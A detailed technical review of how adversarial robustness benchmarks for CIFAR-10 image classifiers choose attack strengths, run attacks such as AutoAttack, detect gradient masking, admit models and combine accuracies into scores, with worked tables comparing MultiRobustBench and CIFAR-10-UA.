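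*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed these curves for studying robustness without first choosing a threshold. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used them to compare 16 defences, half of them on CIFAR-10, and found that the order of two defences can change with the strength of the attack. A later benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), adopted the same curves, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still argues that they should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

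Researchers were slow to take this up. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent machine-learning conferences. Twelve reported results at only one strength, and five more at an arbitrary handful. Risse and colleagues then measured the errors of several small CIFAR-10 networks at three strengths of L∞ noise, all within the range researchers normally use. The table converts their reported errors to accuracies.

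| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. A paper that reported results at only one of these strengths would be accurate but would mislead readers about how the methods compare.

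Even when defences are tested against several attack types, the results can be misleading if each attack is run at only one customary strength. Risse and colleagues compared a margin-trained network designed for L2 noise with one designed for several norms. The first was more robust to L∞ noise at 2/255, and the second was more robust to L2 noise at 0.1. But the networks' robustness curves look much alike for both kinds of noise and cross more than once, so the apparent difference between the two kinds depends on which strengths were tested.

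There is no mathematical limit on how misleading a selection of strengths can be. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of strengths with no strength in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier does better at every strength in the first set and the other does better at every strength in the second. A fine grid helps because accuracy can't rise as the attacker gains more freedom. If a defence has 60% accuracy at one grid point and 55% at the next, its accuracy at any strength in between must be between 55% and 60%.

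Testing at a single strength also makes it easier to overfit. A training method can push a model's errors just past the strength that everyone tests, so that the model resists attacks at 8/255 but fails at 9/255. Risse and colleagues found curves that bend at about the training strength for models trained on datasets of handwritten digits and of clothing, and they suggest that this may be a sign of such overfitting. Testing on a grid of strengths will usually reveal the problem, though it can't prevent it.

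### How the range decides the winner

When a benchmark averages over several attack strengths, the ranking of defences depends on which strengths are included. Two imaginary defences tested against L2 noise illustrate this.

| Defence | ε = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Average of first two | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 35% | 2% | 75% | 46.75% |
| B | 70% | 64% | 45% | 15% | 67% | 48.5% |

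The curves cross between 0.5 and 1. A leads by 8 points if the grid stops at 0.5, and still leads by 61.7% to 59.7% if it stops at 1. B leads by 1.75 points if the grid runs to 2, so its lead depends on including a strength at which it misclassifies 85% of the pictures.

Real defences behave the same way. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained copies of one CIFAR-10 network on L∞ noise of different strengths and tested each copy at all of those strengths.

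| Trained at | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

With one near-tie as the exception, the model that does best under each strength of noise is the one trained at that strength. The average can therefore favour any of the four models, depending on the grid:

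- On clean images, 1/255 and 2/255, the model trained at 1/255 wins with 85.6%.
- Adding 4/255 puts the model trained at 2/255 first, with 79.4%.
- Adding 8/255 puts the model trained at 4/255 first, with 70.6%.
- Adding 5, 6 and 7/255, which Hou and Liu tested separately, puts the model trained at 8/255 first, with 64.0%.

The winning margins are all under one point, so a different training run might change any one of these results. The direction is not an accident, though. The further a grid reaches, and the more of its points lie near the top, the more it rewards training on strong noise. In the last step the range didn't even grow. Filling in the upper half was enough to change the winner. (A further point at 3/255 would not change it back unless the model trained at 4/255 led there by about 7 points, and its lead at 2/255 is under 3.)

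Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the attack strength ε as a second input alongside the image. A small added module uses ε to rescale and shift the network's activations. The network averages 74.7% over the five columns when it is given the true strength for every test, and 73.1% when the input is fixed at 8/255. Both figures beat the best ordinary model in the table, which averages 70.6%. But a defender doesn't know an attack's strength in advance, so a leaderboard could fairly use only the 73.1%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their network needs the strength as an input, and leave the case where it is unknown to later work.

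### MultiRobustBench: twenty equal steps

For each attack type, Dai and colleagues set a highest strength and divided the range below it into 20 equal steps. They also included the untouched image as one condition shared by all the attack types. They list the ranges but don't explain how they chose the highest strengths.

The table also gives the strengths that designers used to train the ranked models and the number of grid points at or below each one. Pixel noise strengths are on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

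| Attack | Highest strength | Step | Strength used in training | Grid points up to that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.1 | 0.005 | 8/255 (0.031) | 6 of 20 |
| L2 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 of 20 |
| L1 | 30 | 1.5 | 2,000/255 (7.84) | 5 of 20 |
| LPIPS | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1 | 20 of 20 |
| StAdv | 0.1 | 0.005 | none | 0 of 20 |
| ReColor | 0.1 | 0.005 | none | 0 of 20 |
| Elastic | 1 | 0.05 | none | 0 of 20 |
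| L1 JPEG | 20 | 1 | none | 0 of 20 |
| L∞ JPEG | 0.2 | 0.01 | none | 0 of 20 |

The paper writes Elastic's range as including 0 but excluding 1, and it is unclear whether this is meant literally. If it is, the first Elastic setting would be a second copy of the untouched image.

The grid's strongest pixel noise is just over three times the usual training strength for L∞, almost four times for L1, and five times for L2. Even for a model trained on all three norms, 45 of the 60 noise settings are stronger than anything in its training, so most of its noise score depends on how it copes with strengths it wasn't trained on.

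The perceptual attack is the exception, because it is run at lower strengths, relative to training, than any other training attack. Designers trained their models with an LPIPS limit of 1, but the grid stops at 0.5. If the LPIPS range had gone to five times the training strength, as the L2 range does, PAT would have faced a much harder test against the kind of attack it was trained on.

#### Where the "% attacks seen" column comes from

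The odd percentages in the "% Attacks Seen" column on MultiRobustBench's site come from this grid. Dai and colleagues count an attack as seen if the model was trained on that type at that strength or a higher one, and they always count the untouched image as seen. The table shows how many of the 181 conditions each kind of training covers.

| Training | Seen settings | Share of 181 |
|---|---|---|
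| No attacks | 1 | 0.55% |
| L2 noise | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.76% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ noise | 5 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 16 | 8.84% |
| LPIPS attack | 20 + 1 = 21 | 11.60% |

By this count, the designer of PAT, who trained on one attack type, saw more of the test than designers who trained on three, but only because the LPIPS range stops early. If Dai and colleagues had divided the L2 range from 0 to 0.5 into 20 steps, a model trained on L2 noise would have covered 21 settings, the same 11.60% as PAT, without any change to its training. The column correctly counts grid points, but it is a poor guide to how much a designer knew about the attacks. The names of the attack types used in training, which the leaderboard also lists, are a better guide.

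### CIFAR-10-UA: doubling the strength

Kang and colleagues wanted every attack type to cover a similar range of difficulty, from almost harmless to very damaging, so they used trained models to set the strengths. Their fullest description of the procedure, for ImageNet-UA, is as follows.

1. Start at the largest strength that does almost no harm. On the ImageNet subset, this means that a model trained against the attack keeps within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary model scores on untouched pictures.
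2. Keep doubling the strength until even a model trained against the attack falls below 25%, or until the pictures start to confuse people.
3. At each of these strengths, record the best accuracy that any model trained against the attack achieves. This is the reference accuracy.
4. Keep the six strengths whose reference accuracies, taken in order, come closest to the six for L∞ noise. Closeness here means the smallest sum of the absolute differences.

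Gabor, the attack that covers a picture with striped noise, illustrates the last step. Doubling the strength from 6.25 up to 3,200 gave ten candidates, from which six can be chosen in 210 ways. The reference accuracies for L∞ noise were 84.6%, 82.1%, 76.2%, 66.9%, 40.1% and 12.9%. The closest match came from Gabor strengths of 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, which gave accuracies of 84.0%, 79.8%, 79.8%, 66.2%, 44.7% and 14.6%. The differences add up to 13.5 points. The suite therefore includes no strengths between 25 and 400, apparently because accuracy falls only slowly over that range.

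For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues say they used a similar procedure, but stopped doubling once the trained model's accuracy fell below 40%. They set this threshold higher because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a guess is more often right. The resulting strengths are below, with reference accuracies in brackets. L∞, L2 and L1 strengths are on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

| Attack | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
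|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 (91.0%) | 2 (87.8%) | 4 (81.6%) | 8 (71.3%) | 16 (46.5%) | 32 (23.1%) |
| L2 | 40 (90.1%) | 80 (86.4%) | 160 (79.6%) | 320 (67.3%) | 640 (49.9%) | 2,560 (17.3%) |
| L1 | 195 (92.2%) | 390 (90.0%) | 780 (83.2%) | 1,560 (73.8%) | 6,240 (47.4%) | 24,960 (35.3%) |
| JPEG | 0.03125 (89.7%) | 0.0625 (87.0%) | 0.125 (83.1%) | 0.25 (78.6%) | 0.5 (69.7%) | 1 (35.4%) |
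| Elastic | 0.125 (87.4%) | 0.25 (81.3%) | 0.5 (72.1%) | 1 (58.2%) | 2 (45.4%) | 8 (27.8%) |

L2, L1 and Elastic each skip at least one doubling near the top, which suggests that Kang and colleagues matched these strengths to L∞ as well. The match is good for L2, whose accuracies stay within 6 points of those for L∞ at every strength, but poor for JPEG. At the fifth strength, the reference accuracy is still 69.7% for JPEG, against 46.5% for L∞. Doubling JPEG's strength once more halves the accuracy, so no strength in the doubling sequence would have given a value in between.

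The reference accuracies look high beside other results for CIFAR-10. At 8 levels of L∞ noise, the table lists 71.3%, while the L∞-trained model that Laidlaw and colleagues tested reached 49.0%. This is partly because Kang and colleagues used targeted attacks, which succeed only if the classifier gives one particular wrong label, picked at random for each picture. That is harder than causing just any error. Anyone comparing a new defence with these accuracies has to run the same kind of attack.

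### What each grid favours

MultiRobustBench spaces its settings in equal steps, so half of the settings for each attack lie in the upper half of its range, which is a single doubling. CIFAR-10-UA spaces its settings by doublings and would normally have only one of six in that same range. Equal steps therefore give more credit than doublings for resisting strong attacks and less for resisting weak ones.

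In the table comparing defences A and B, each of the four strengths was double the one before, and B led by 1.75 points on average. If the benchmark instead used eight equally spaced strengths from 0.25 to 2, and accuracy fell in a straight line between the known values, A would average 36.9% and B 42.3%. B's lead would grow to more than 5 points over the same range.

CIFAR-10-UA also tests more often than MultiRobustBench at the strengths that designers train for. Of its 18 settings for L∞, L2 and L1 noise, ten lie within the usual training strengths, compared with 15 out of 60 on MultiRobustBench. But its strongest settings are extreme, with L2 noise up to about 10 and L1 noise up to about 98 on the 0-to-1 colour scale, while MultiRobustBench stops at 2.5 and 30.

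Which spacing is better depends on whether the attacker has to avoid notice. An attacker who does will use weak changes, so the lower end of the range matters most. If nobody is looking at the pictures, the attacker has little reason to hold back, and the strong settings are the realistic ones. Neither paper offers evidence about how strong real attacks are, so both ways of spacing the grid are conventions.

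The six-point grid has a wide gap at the top, where L2 noise jumps from 640 to 2,560, or from 2.5 to 10 on the smaller scale. If a defence scores 45% before the jump and 5% after it, readers can't tell whether it failed at 3 or at 9. MultiRobustBench tests L2 noise at every eighth of a unit, so its charts are better for finding the strength at which a defence fails.

Matching by difficulty prevents an attack from dominating the results merely because it was given a wide range of strengths. MultiRobustBench's ranges have no such safeguard, so the twentieth step may be devastating for one attack type and mild for another. Dai and colleagues correct for this afterwards by dividing each accuracy by a reference accuracy. This changes how much each result counts but can't add information, so if a range stops before an attack begins to lower accuracy, every defence will still look good on it.

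The matched strengths also depend on the models that Kang and colleagues could train in 2019. They report difficulty training CIFAR-10 models on L1 and L2 noise at higher strengths than they list, and suspect that the small size of the images caused this. A better training method would raise the reference accuracies and might call for different strengths. Recalibrating would keep the difficulty levels matched, but new results could no longer be compared with those of defences tested earlier. Equal steps avoid this problem because they don't depend on any model.

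### Where the grid should stop

Running very strong attacks helps evaluators check that the attack itself works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends increasing the attack strength until accuracy reaches 0%. With enough freedom, an attacker could replace a frog with a grey square or a truck, and no classifier could still identify the frog. If a model's measured accuracy levels off at 20% however strong the attack becomes, the attack is failing to find images that fool the model, and the results at lower strengths are suspect too.

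That is a reason to run attacks at such strengths, but not to include the results in a score, because once the picture no longer looks like a frog, a change in the classifier's answer is not an error.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of where the trouble might begin. At 8/255, an L∞ attacker can darken one part of a picture by 8 levels and lighten another by 8, which removes a contrast of up to 16 levels. At the top of MultiRobustBench's range the figure is 51 levels, and on CIFAR-10-UA it is 64. A green frog on green leaves could lose its outline. For L2 noise, suppose that the attacker spends everything on one quarter of the picture:

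| L2 strength | Where it comes from | Shift for every number in a quarter of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | usual training strength | under 5 levels |
| 2.5 | top of MultiRobustBench's range | 23 levels |
| 10 | top of CIFAR-10-UA's range | 92 levels |

An attacker who can shift each number up or down by 92 levels could paint over a low-contrast object of that size. With a shift of 23 levels, the attacker could paint over only a faint one.

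These figures describe what the attacker could do. In practice, the search finds whatever fools the classifier most easily, which for a weak model is usually a change that a person would ignore. Fewer such changes fool a very robust model, so its remaining errors may increasingly come from changes that really do make the picture look like something else. If so, attack strengths at which the class is no longer clear would penalise the best defences most and make them look more alike than they are.

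The most direct way to find the limit is to show people the attacked pictures and ask what they see. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues report doing this for their CIFAR-10 attacks. The human study of the revised ImageNet suite used medium strengths and larger photographs, so it can't show whether people can recognise a frog in a picture 32 pixels wide after 25 levels of noise.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether people can still recognise the pictures. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues describe a stopping rule based only on a model's accuracy, without the check for pictures that confuse people. That check seems to have mattered on the ImageNet subset, where the reference accuracy at the strongest fog is still 64.7%, far above the 25% at which the doubling would otherwise have stopped. The pictures had probably started to confuse people while a model trained on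 fog could still classify most of them. People might also recognise pictures that defeat every current model, so a reference accuracy of 17.3%, as for the strongest L2 noise on CIFAR-10-UA, is a warning sign but not proof that the pictures no longer show their class.

If people can't recognise the class in images attacked at the highest strengths, a high score there is no longer a good sign. A classifier that still answers "frog" has learned to ignore changes that should affect its answer, and the benchmark rewards it for this. Each unrecognisable setting has a slight effect on a leaderboard that averages over settings, but the effect could be much larger on a worst-case leaderboard, where one setting decides the whole score.

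Risse and colleagues argue that the line between small and large changes has to come from the data, and note that researchers have settled on standard strengths without giving reasons. A benchmark could draw that line with a fairly cheap study. The organisers would show people a few hundred test pictures at several strengths of each attack, and stop scoring once people become clearly less accurate than they are on untouched pictures. The stronger settings could stay in the charts as a check on the attacks.

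Until somebody does this for MultiRobustBench's grid, readers can do a rough check with the published sample pictures and the site's charts. They can find the strongest setting at which the pictures are still clear and compare the defences up to that strength. For defences A and B, a reader who couldn't recognise the pictures at ε = 2 would drop that column and rank A above B.

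## Running the attacks: cost, reliability and which models are admitted

MultiRobustBench requires an evaluator to run 180 attacks on 10,000 test images for every model. Dai and colleagues save time by skipping most of the attack strengths for each image and leaving out half of the standard test for pixel noise. Both shortcuts can make a defence look more robust than it is.

### From pictures to accuracies

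The L∞ attack has 20 strengths, from 0.005 to 0.1. Instead of attacking each picture at all of them, Dai and colleagues use a binary search to find the smallest strength at which the model misclassifies the picture. For one frog, the search might go like this:

1. Attack at the tenth strength, 0.05. The model answers "bird", so the threshold is 0.05 or lower.
2. Attack at the fifth strength, 0.025. The model still answers "frog", so the threshold is higher than 0.025.
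3. Attack at the seventh strength, 0.035. The model answers "bird".
4. Attack at the sixth strength, 0.03. The model answers "frog", so the threshold is 0.035.

Four attacks have matched the results of 20, and no picture needs more than five for each attack type. With nine attack types and 10,000 pictures, that is at most 450,000 attacks per model instead of 1.8 million.

The thresholds then give the accuracy at all 20 strengths, as they do for a robustness curve. A picture that the model misclassifies before any attack counts as an error at every strength.

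### When a stronger attack does worse

Binary search assumes, though Dai and colleagues do not say so, that an attack that fails at one strength would also fail at every lower strength. For pixel noise, this would be true of a perfect attacker, because every change allowed at 0.035 is also allowed at 0.05. But a real attack takes a limited number of steps and may fail at 0.05 even if it succeeds at 0.035. One possible reason is that step size often increases with strength, so the attack takes bigger steps at 0.05 and can skip over a small region where the model makes errors.

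Suppose the first attack on the frog, at 0.05, had failed for this reason. The evaluator would then have tried only higher strengths, and might have settled on a threshold of 0.075. The frog would have counted as safe at the eight strengths from 0.035 to 0.07, even though the attacker could have fooled the model at each of them.

For pixel noise, these mistakes can only make accuracy look higher than it would if the evaluator attacked at all 20 strengths. If an attack succeeds at 0.035, the evaluator can count the picture as misclassified at every higher strength, because the same altered picture is within those limits too. But if an attack fails, one at a lower strength might still succeed, and binary search skips the lower strengths after a failure.

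Because MultiRobustBench uses binary search, its charts also can't show one sign of a failing attack, which is accuracy that rises as the attack gets stronger. An evaluator who ran every strength separately might see such a rise, but accuracies counted from thresholds can never rise.

The assumption is less reliable for StAdv and ReColor, because their strength setting changes the weight of a penalty in the sum the attacker minimises. For StAdv, the weight falls from 0.5 at the weakest setting to 0.025 at the strongest, so the attacker solves a somewhat different problem each time. To see how much this matters, an evaluator could attack a few hundred pictures at all 20 strengths and count how often a stronger attack fails where a weaker one succeeded. Dai and colleagues don't report such a check.

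### AutoAttack, and the half that MultiRobustBench runs

For pixel noise, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. It runs them in order, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training.
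- **APGD-T** searches in the same way but aims at particular wrong classes, using a loss based on the gaps between the classifier's raw scores for each class. The loss divides by the spread of the scores, so a model can't weaken the attack by multiplying all its scores by a constant.
- **FAB-T** also aims at particular wrong classes, and looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack. It tries random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps the ones that help.

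Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack partly because it finds lower accuracies than the original papers reported for almost all the models they list. But it takes a lot of computation, which *Adversarial Frontiers* measures in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one. Under L2 noise, AutoAttack needed 195 queries per picture on a CIFAR-10 model with 0% robust accuracy and 7,566 on one with 77.1%. These figures suggest that a picture that survives all four attacks needs nearly 10,000 queries, so the best defences also take the most computation to test.

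MultiRobustBench tests 60 settings of pixel noise, so Dai and colleagues run only APGD-T and FAB-T to save time. Leaving out APGD-CE probably makes little difference, because APGD-T does a similar search with a loss that is harder to weaken. It is riskier to leave out Square Attack, which is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on gradients.

The benchmark attacks the other six types as follows.

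| Attack type | Search | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| StAdv, ReColor | one gradient-based attack each | 20 |
| LPIPS | PPGD and LPA | 40 |
| Elastic, L1 JPEG, L∞ JPEG | the attacks from Kang and colleagues | their default settings |

Twenty steps is not many for StAdv, which has 2,048 numbers to adjust. Each attack in *Adversarial Frontiers* can run for 500 steps. A longer search would probably find more errors, so the accuracies for StAdv and ReColor are likely to be further above the true values than those for pixel noise. Dividing by the reference accuracy can partly correct for this, but only if the search works about equally well against the reference model and the defence.

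### Gradient masking

Every failed attack counts as robustness, so a defence can raise its score by making attacks fail without removing the errors they are meant to find. This is called gradient masking, and it can be accidental or deliberate. Suppose a model rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. A slightly larger change can still push the value to the next level and help to fool the model.

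Croce and colleagues describe a model by Xiao and colleagues that shows how much this can matter. The table gives its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the tests became stronger.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks | more than 28% |
| All of AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.40% |

A black-box attacker has less information than a white-box one, so it should not do better. When it does, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack now issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. MultiRobustBench can't issue this warning because it doesn't run Square Attack. Its two attacks for pixel noise are among the three in the table's second row, so the model by Xiao and colleagues would also have scored more than 28% against them.

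Masking this severe seems to be rare among the kinds of model the leaderboards accept. By the 2021 revision of their paper, Croce and colleagues had flagged only this one model in more than 120 evaluations. The sixteen models on MultiRobustBench may well have no such problem, but the benchmark's tests can't rule it out. Readers can check its charts for the sign described earlier, accuracy that levels off well above zero.

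Models trained with well-known methods still need to be checked for gradient masking. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain combinations of settings, such as batch size and learning rate. The model in second place on MultiRobustBench's average board was trained with TRADES. This isn't evidence that its gradients are masked, but running Square Attack on it would be a sensible precaution.

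### The 69.14 that isn't on the board

In their experiment with a million synthetic images, Dai and colleagues used PAT to train a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. Its average score was 69.14, higher than the 67.76 of the leaderboard's top model, a much larger network. They call this the state of the art compared with the other models on the leaderboard.

To save computation, however, Dai and colleagues tested the ResNet-18 with weaker attacks. They used ten steps of ordinary projected gradient descent for L2 and L∞ noise, and APGD-CE for L1 noise. The leaderboard's models had to withstand both APGD-T and FAB-T. Dai and colleagues say that scores from the weaker tests are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's, which weakens the claim to first place.

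A fairly small error could reverse the order. The ResNet-18 leads by 1.38 points, and 60 of the 181 conditions in the score are pixel noise, so its lead would disappear if the weaker attacks had raised its noise scores by about 4.2 points on average. That is about 2 points of robust accuracy where the reference accuracy is 50%.

An error of this size is plausible. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's designers used it to re-test more than 50 published defences and found lower accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Some of those defences had masked gradients, so the drop for an ordinary adversarially trained model would probably be smaller, but about 2 points would be enough.

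Dai and colleagues also used robust accuracy on the test pictures to choose which version of the ResNet-18 to keep, so its results look slightly better than they would on new pictures.

The experiment still supports its main conclusion, that extra data improves the average score, because the models with and without extra data went through the same tests. It is not known whether the ResNet-18 would lead the board, but running the two missing attacks could settle that.

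### Which models may enter

MultiRobustBench focuses on models that meet three conditions taken from RobustBench. A model must have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same picture, and contain no optimisation loop. Each condition excludes a kind of defence that standard attacks can't test reliably.

| Excluded defences | Problem for standard attacks | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
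| Models that round their inputs | The gradient is zero | Replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing gradients |
| Models that use randomness | The gradient changes from run to run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture | Computing the gradient is very hard or expensive | Design a special loss for the attack |

Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define. Suppose a randomised model labels an attacked picture correctly 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit the picture only once will probably fail, but with 20 submissions the chance of at least one error rises to 88%, if the errors are independent. A benchmark would have to decide how many attempts to allow, and the ranking could depend on that number.

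The conditions also exclude diffusion-based purification. In this defence, a generative model adds random noise to the picture and then removes it in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too, before the classifier sees the picture. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found that the apparent robustness of these defences collapses when an evaluator computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not prevent this. If MultiRobustBench had accepted these defences and run its usual attacks on them, some might have ranked highly for robustness that they did not have.

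The main argument for the conditions is that no standard test works well across the excluded defences, so evaluators would need to design a new attack for each one, which takes a lot of time. Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable leaderboard to one open to every defence that might drastically overestimate the robustness of some. They also say they know of no competitive defence that relies only on zero gradients, so excluding such defences may lose little of value.

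The condition on randomness has a more serious drawback, because it excludes randomised smoothing from the ranking. This method classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. It can come with a statistical guarantee that no L2 change below a certain size will alter the result, which is evidence that no attack can provide. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests become available.

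The conditions also do not guarantee accurate results for accepted models. The model by Xiao and colleagues met all three, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack was more than twice its accuracy under a stronger black-box attack.

On balance, the conditions seem right for a ranking that relies on automatic tests, but they narrow what first place means. All sixteen models on MultiRobustBench get their robustness from training, so the ranking can't show whether this approach is better than cleaning up the picture or using randomness. A separate, unranked list of other defences, with the results of attacks designed for each one, would help readers make that comparison.

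RobustBench also requires designers to describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Designers don't have to publish the model. The organisers accept some results without the model for a limited time, but mark them as unverified. They also publish the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each model alongside AutoAttack's figure. For the leading L∞ model in the 2021 revision, the lowest accuracy found was 66.56% and AutoAttack's figure was 66.58%.

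### Finding the threshold in one run

An ordinary attack shows only whether it can fool the model at one strength, so MultiRobustBench needs up to five runs per picture for each attack type. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB-T, instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The size of that change is the picture's threshold, so one run per picture is enough to estimate accuracy at every strength.

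*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, combines several such attacks. One of them, APGD-min, adapts the search used in AutoAttack. It starts with an estimate of how far the picture is from being misclassified, then lowers the limit on the change to the picture each time it succeeds and raises it each time it fails.

The paper's method starts with a pool of seven algorithms, most with optional restarts and all with versions that aim at particular classes. A selection procedure then decides how to divide a fixed number of queries among them:

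1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each possible increase in an attack's share of the queries, measure how much closer the combined result gets to the best result from the whole pool.
3. Make the increase with the largest gain per extra query.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or no increase helps.

The researchers used 17 models to choose the combinations and tested them on 13 others, eight of which were CIFAR-10 models. They tested each model on 1,000 pictures. The table compares their largest combinations, which use 12,000 queries per picture, with the full version of AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

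| Noise | At least as good over the whole range | At least as good at the standard strength | Average accuracy found at the standard strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The new combinations are clearly better for L2 noise, while AutoAttack remains slightly better for L∞ noise at the strength that RobustBench uses. The comparison over the whole range may be a little unfair to AutoAttack, because the researchers ran it at ten strengths and joined the results with straight lines. These lines can lie above the true curve, which makes the attack look weaker.

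For a benchmark with 20 strengths, the new method's main attraction is that it uses fewer queries. It covers all strengths with 12,000 queries per picture, while AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 at a single strength on the same models. MultiRobustBench would probably save less than these figures suggest, because it uses only two of AutoAttack's parts and skips most strengths.

The method can also reject weak models early. Extra queries can only lower a model's measured accuracy, so more testing can't help a new model that already scores lower than an established model tested with more queries. In the paper's example, a model trained on L1, L2 and L∞ noise had lower accuracy after 4,000 queries than a leading L∞ model had after 12,000, at every strength of L∞ noise.

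The new method could replace the search for only three of MultiRobustBench's nine attack types, because it doesn't yet cover warping, recolouring or the others. Like the current tests for pixel noise, it relies on gradients for all its attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that it can't fairly test models that mask their gradients.

### Auto-ART: screening a model before attacking it

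Talluri released Auto-ART as open-source software with a preprint in April 2026. It first checks for gradient masking. If the results look suspicious, it marks them as unreliable and changes which attacks it runs. It then tests the model against L1, L2 and L∞ noise as well as spatial and other changes, and reports the average and worst accuracy.

The screening stage also gives each model a quick robustness score without running any attacks. The score compares the distances between classes with the distances within them in the network's internal representation of the pictures. The idea is that a model should be harder to fool if it keeps frogs close together and far from birds.

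The preprint reports that the screening's masking check identified 92% of 12 known cases, which would be 11, and that its quick score ranked ten RobustBench models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack did. It also reports that the models' worst accuracy over several types of attack averaged 23.5 points below their accuracy under L∞ noise.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures:

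- Talluri chose the threshold for the main masking signal so that it would detect at least 92% of the same 12 cases. The result therefore doesn't show how well the check would work on new models.
- That signal measures the average size of the gradients and treats large values as suspicious. A model that rounds its inputs could have gradients of zero and get the best possible result. The full check combines three signals and might still catch it.
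- The check flags a model by Wong and colleagues that was trained with a fast form of adversarial training. RobustBench included a model of theirs in 2021 and did not flag it, so this may be a false alarm.
- The text says that AutoAttack takes about 360 seconds per model, while a table gives between 1,080 and 5,420. The claim that screening is 30 times faster matches only the first figure.
- The preprint credits a WideResNet-28-10 with 64.58% accuracy, but RobustBench lists that result for a much larger network, a WideResNet-106-16.
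- The abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst accuracy. According to the results, that gap is 11.2 points.

Auto-ART and MultiRobustBench use the name "competitiveness ratio" for different calculations, so their scores are not comparable. Auto-ART divides a model's average accuracy by that model's best accuracy on any one norm, while MultiRobustBench divides by the accuracy of models trained for each attack.

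Screening models before spending days on attacks is a good idea, but this evidence is too weak for a leaderboard to rely on Auto-ART's screening method. MultiRobustBench could borrow a simpler check from AutoAttack by running Square Attack on the images that survive APGD-T and FAB-T, at one strength for each kind of noise. AutoAttack's warning threshold of 0.2 percentage points equals 20 images in the full set of 10,000 but only two in a sample of 1,000, so an evaluator who wanted to save time would do better to test fewer strengths than fewer images.

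## Turning the accuracies into one score

MultiRobustBench gives each model 181 accuracies, one for each of the 180 attacks and one for the untouched images. Ranking the models requires a single score for each. There are several reasonable ways to calculate this score, and they can rank the same two defences in opposite orders.

In the formulas below, P stands for one condition, either an attack type at one strength or the untouched images. The defence's robust accuracy under P is acc(P). The reference accuracy, acc\*(P), is the accuracy of a model trained directly against P.

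### Scores that use raw accuracy

The simplest score is the plain average:

average accuracy = mean of acc(P) over all conditions.

The mean accuracy across conditions estimates how often the defence would be right if every condition were equally likely, and calculating it doesn't require training reference models. Kang and colleagues adopted this score, under the name UA2, for the 2023 revision of their benchmark, with separate versions for low, medium and high attack strengths.

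A plain average gives a point of accuracy the same weight against every attack, but defences can differ more against some attacks than others. If no defence gets above 20% against one attack, two defences can differ by at most 20 points there. If the best defence reaches 70% against another, they can differ by up to 70 points. The easier attack will therefore tend to decide the ranking. Dai and colleagues object to the plain average for this reason.

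Union accuracy is stricter:

union accuracy = share of images classified correctly under every P.

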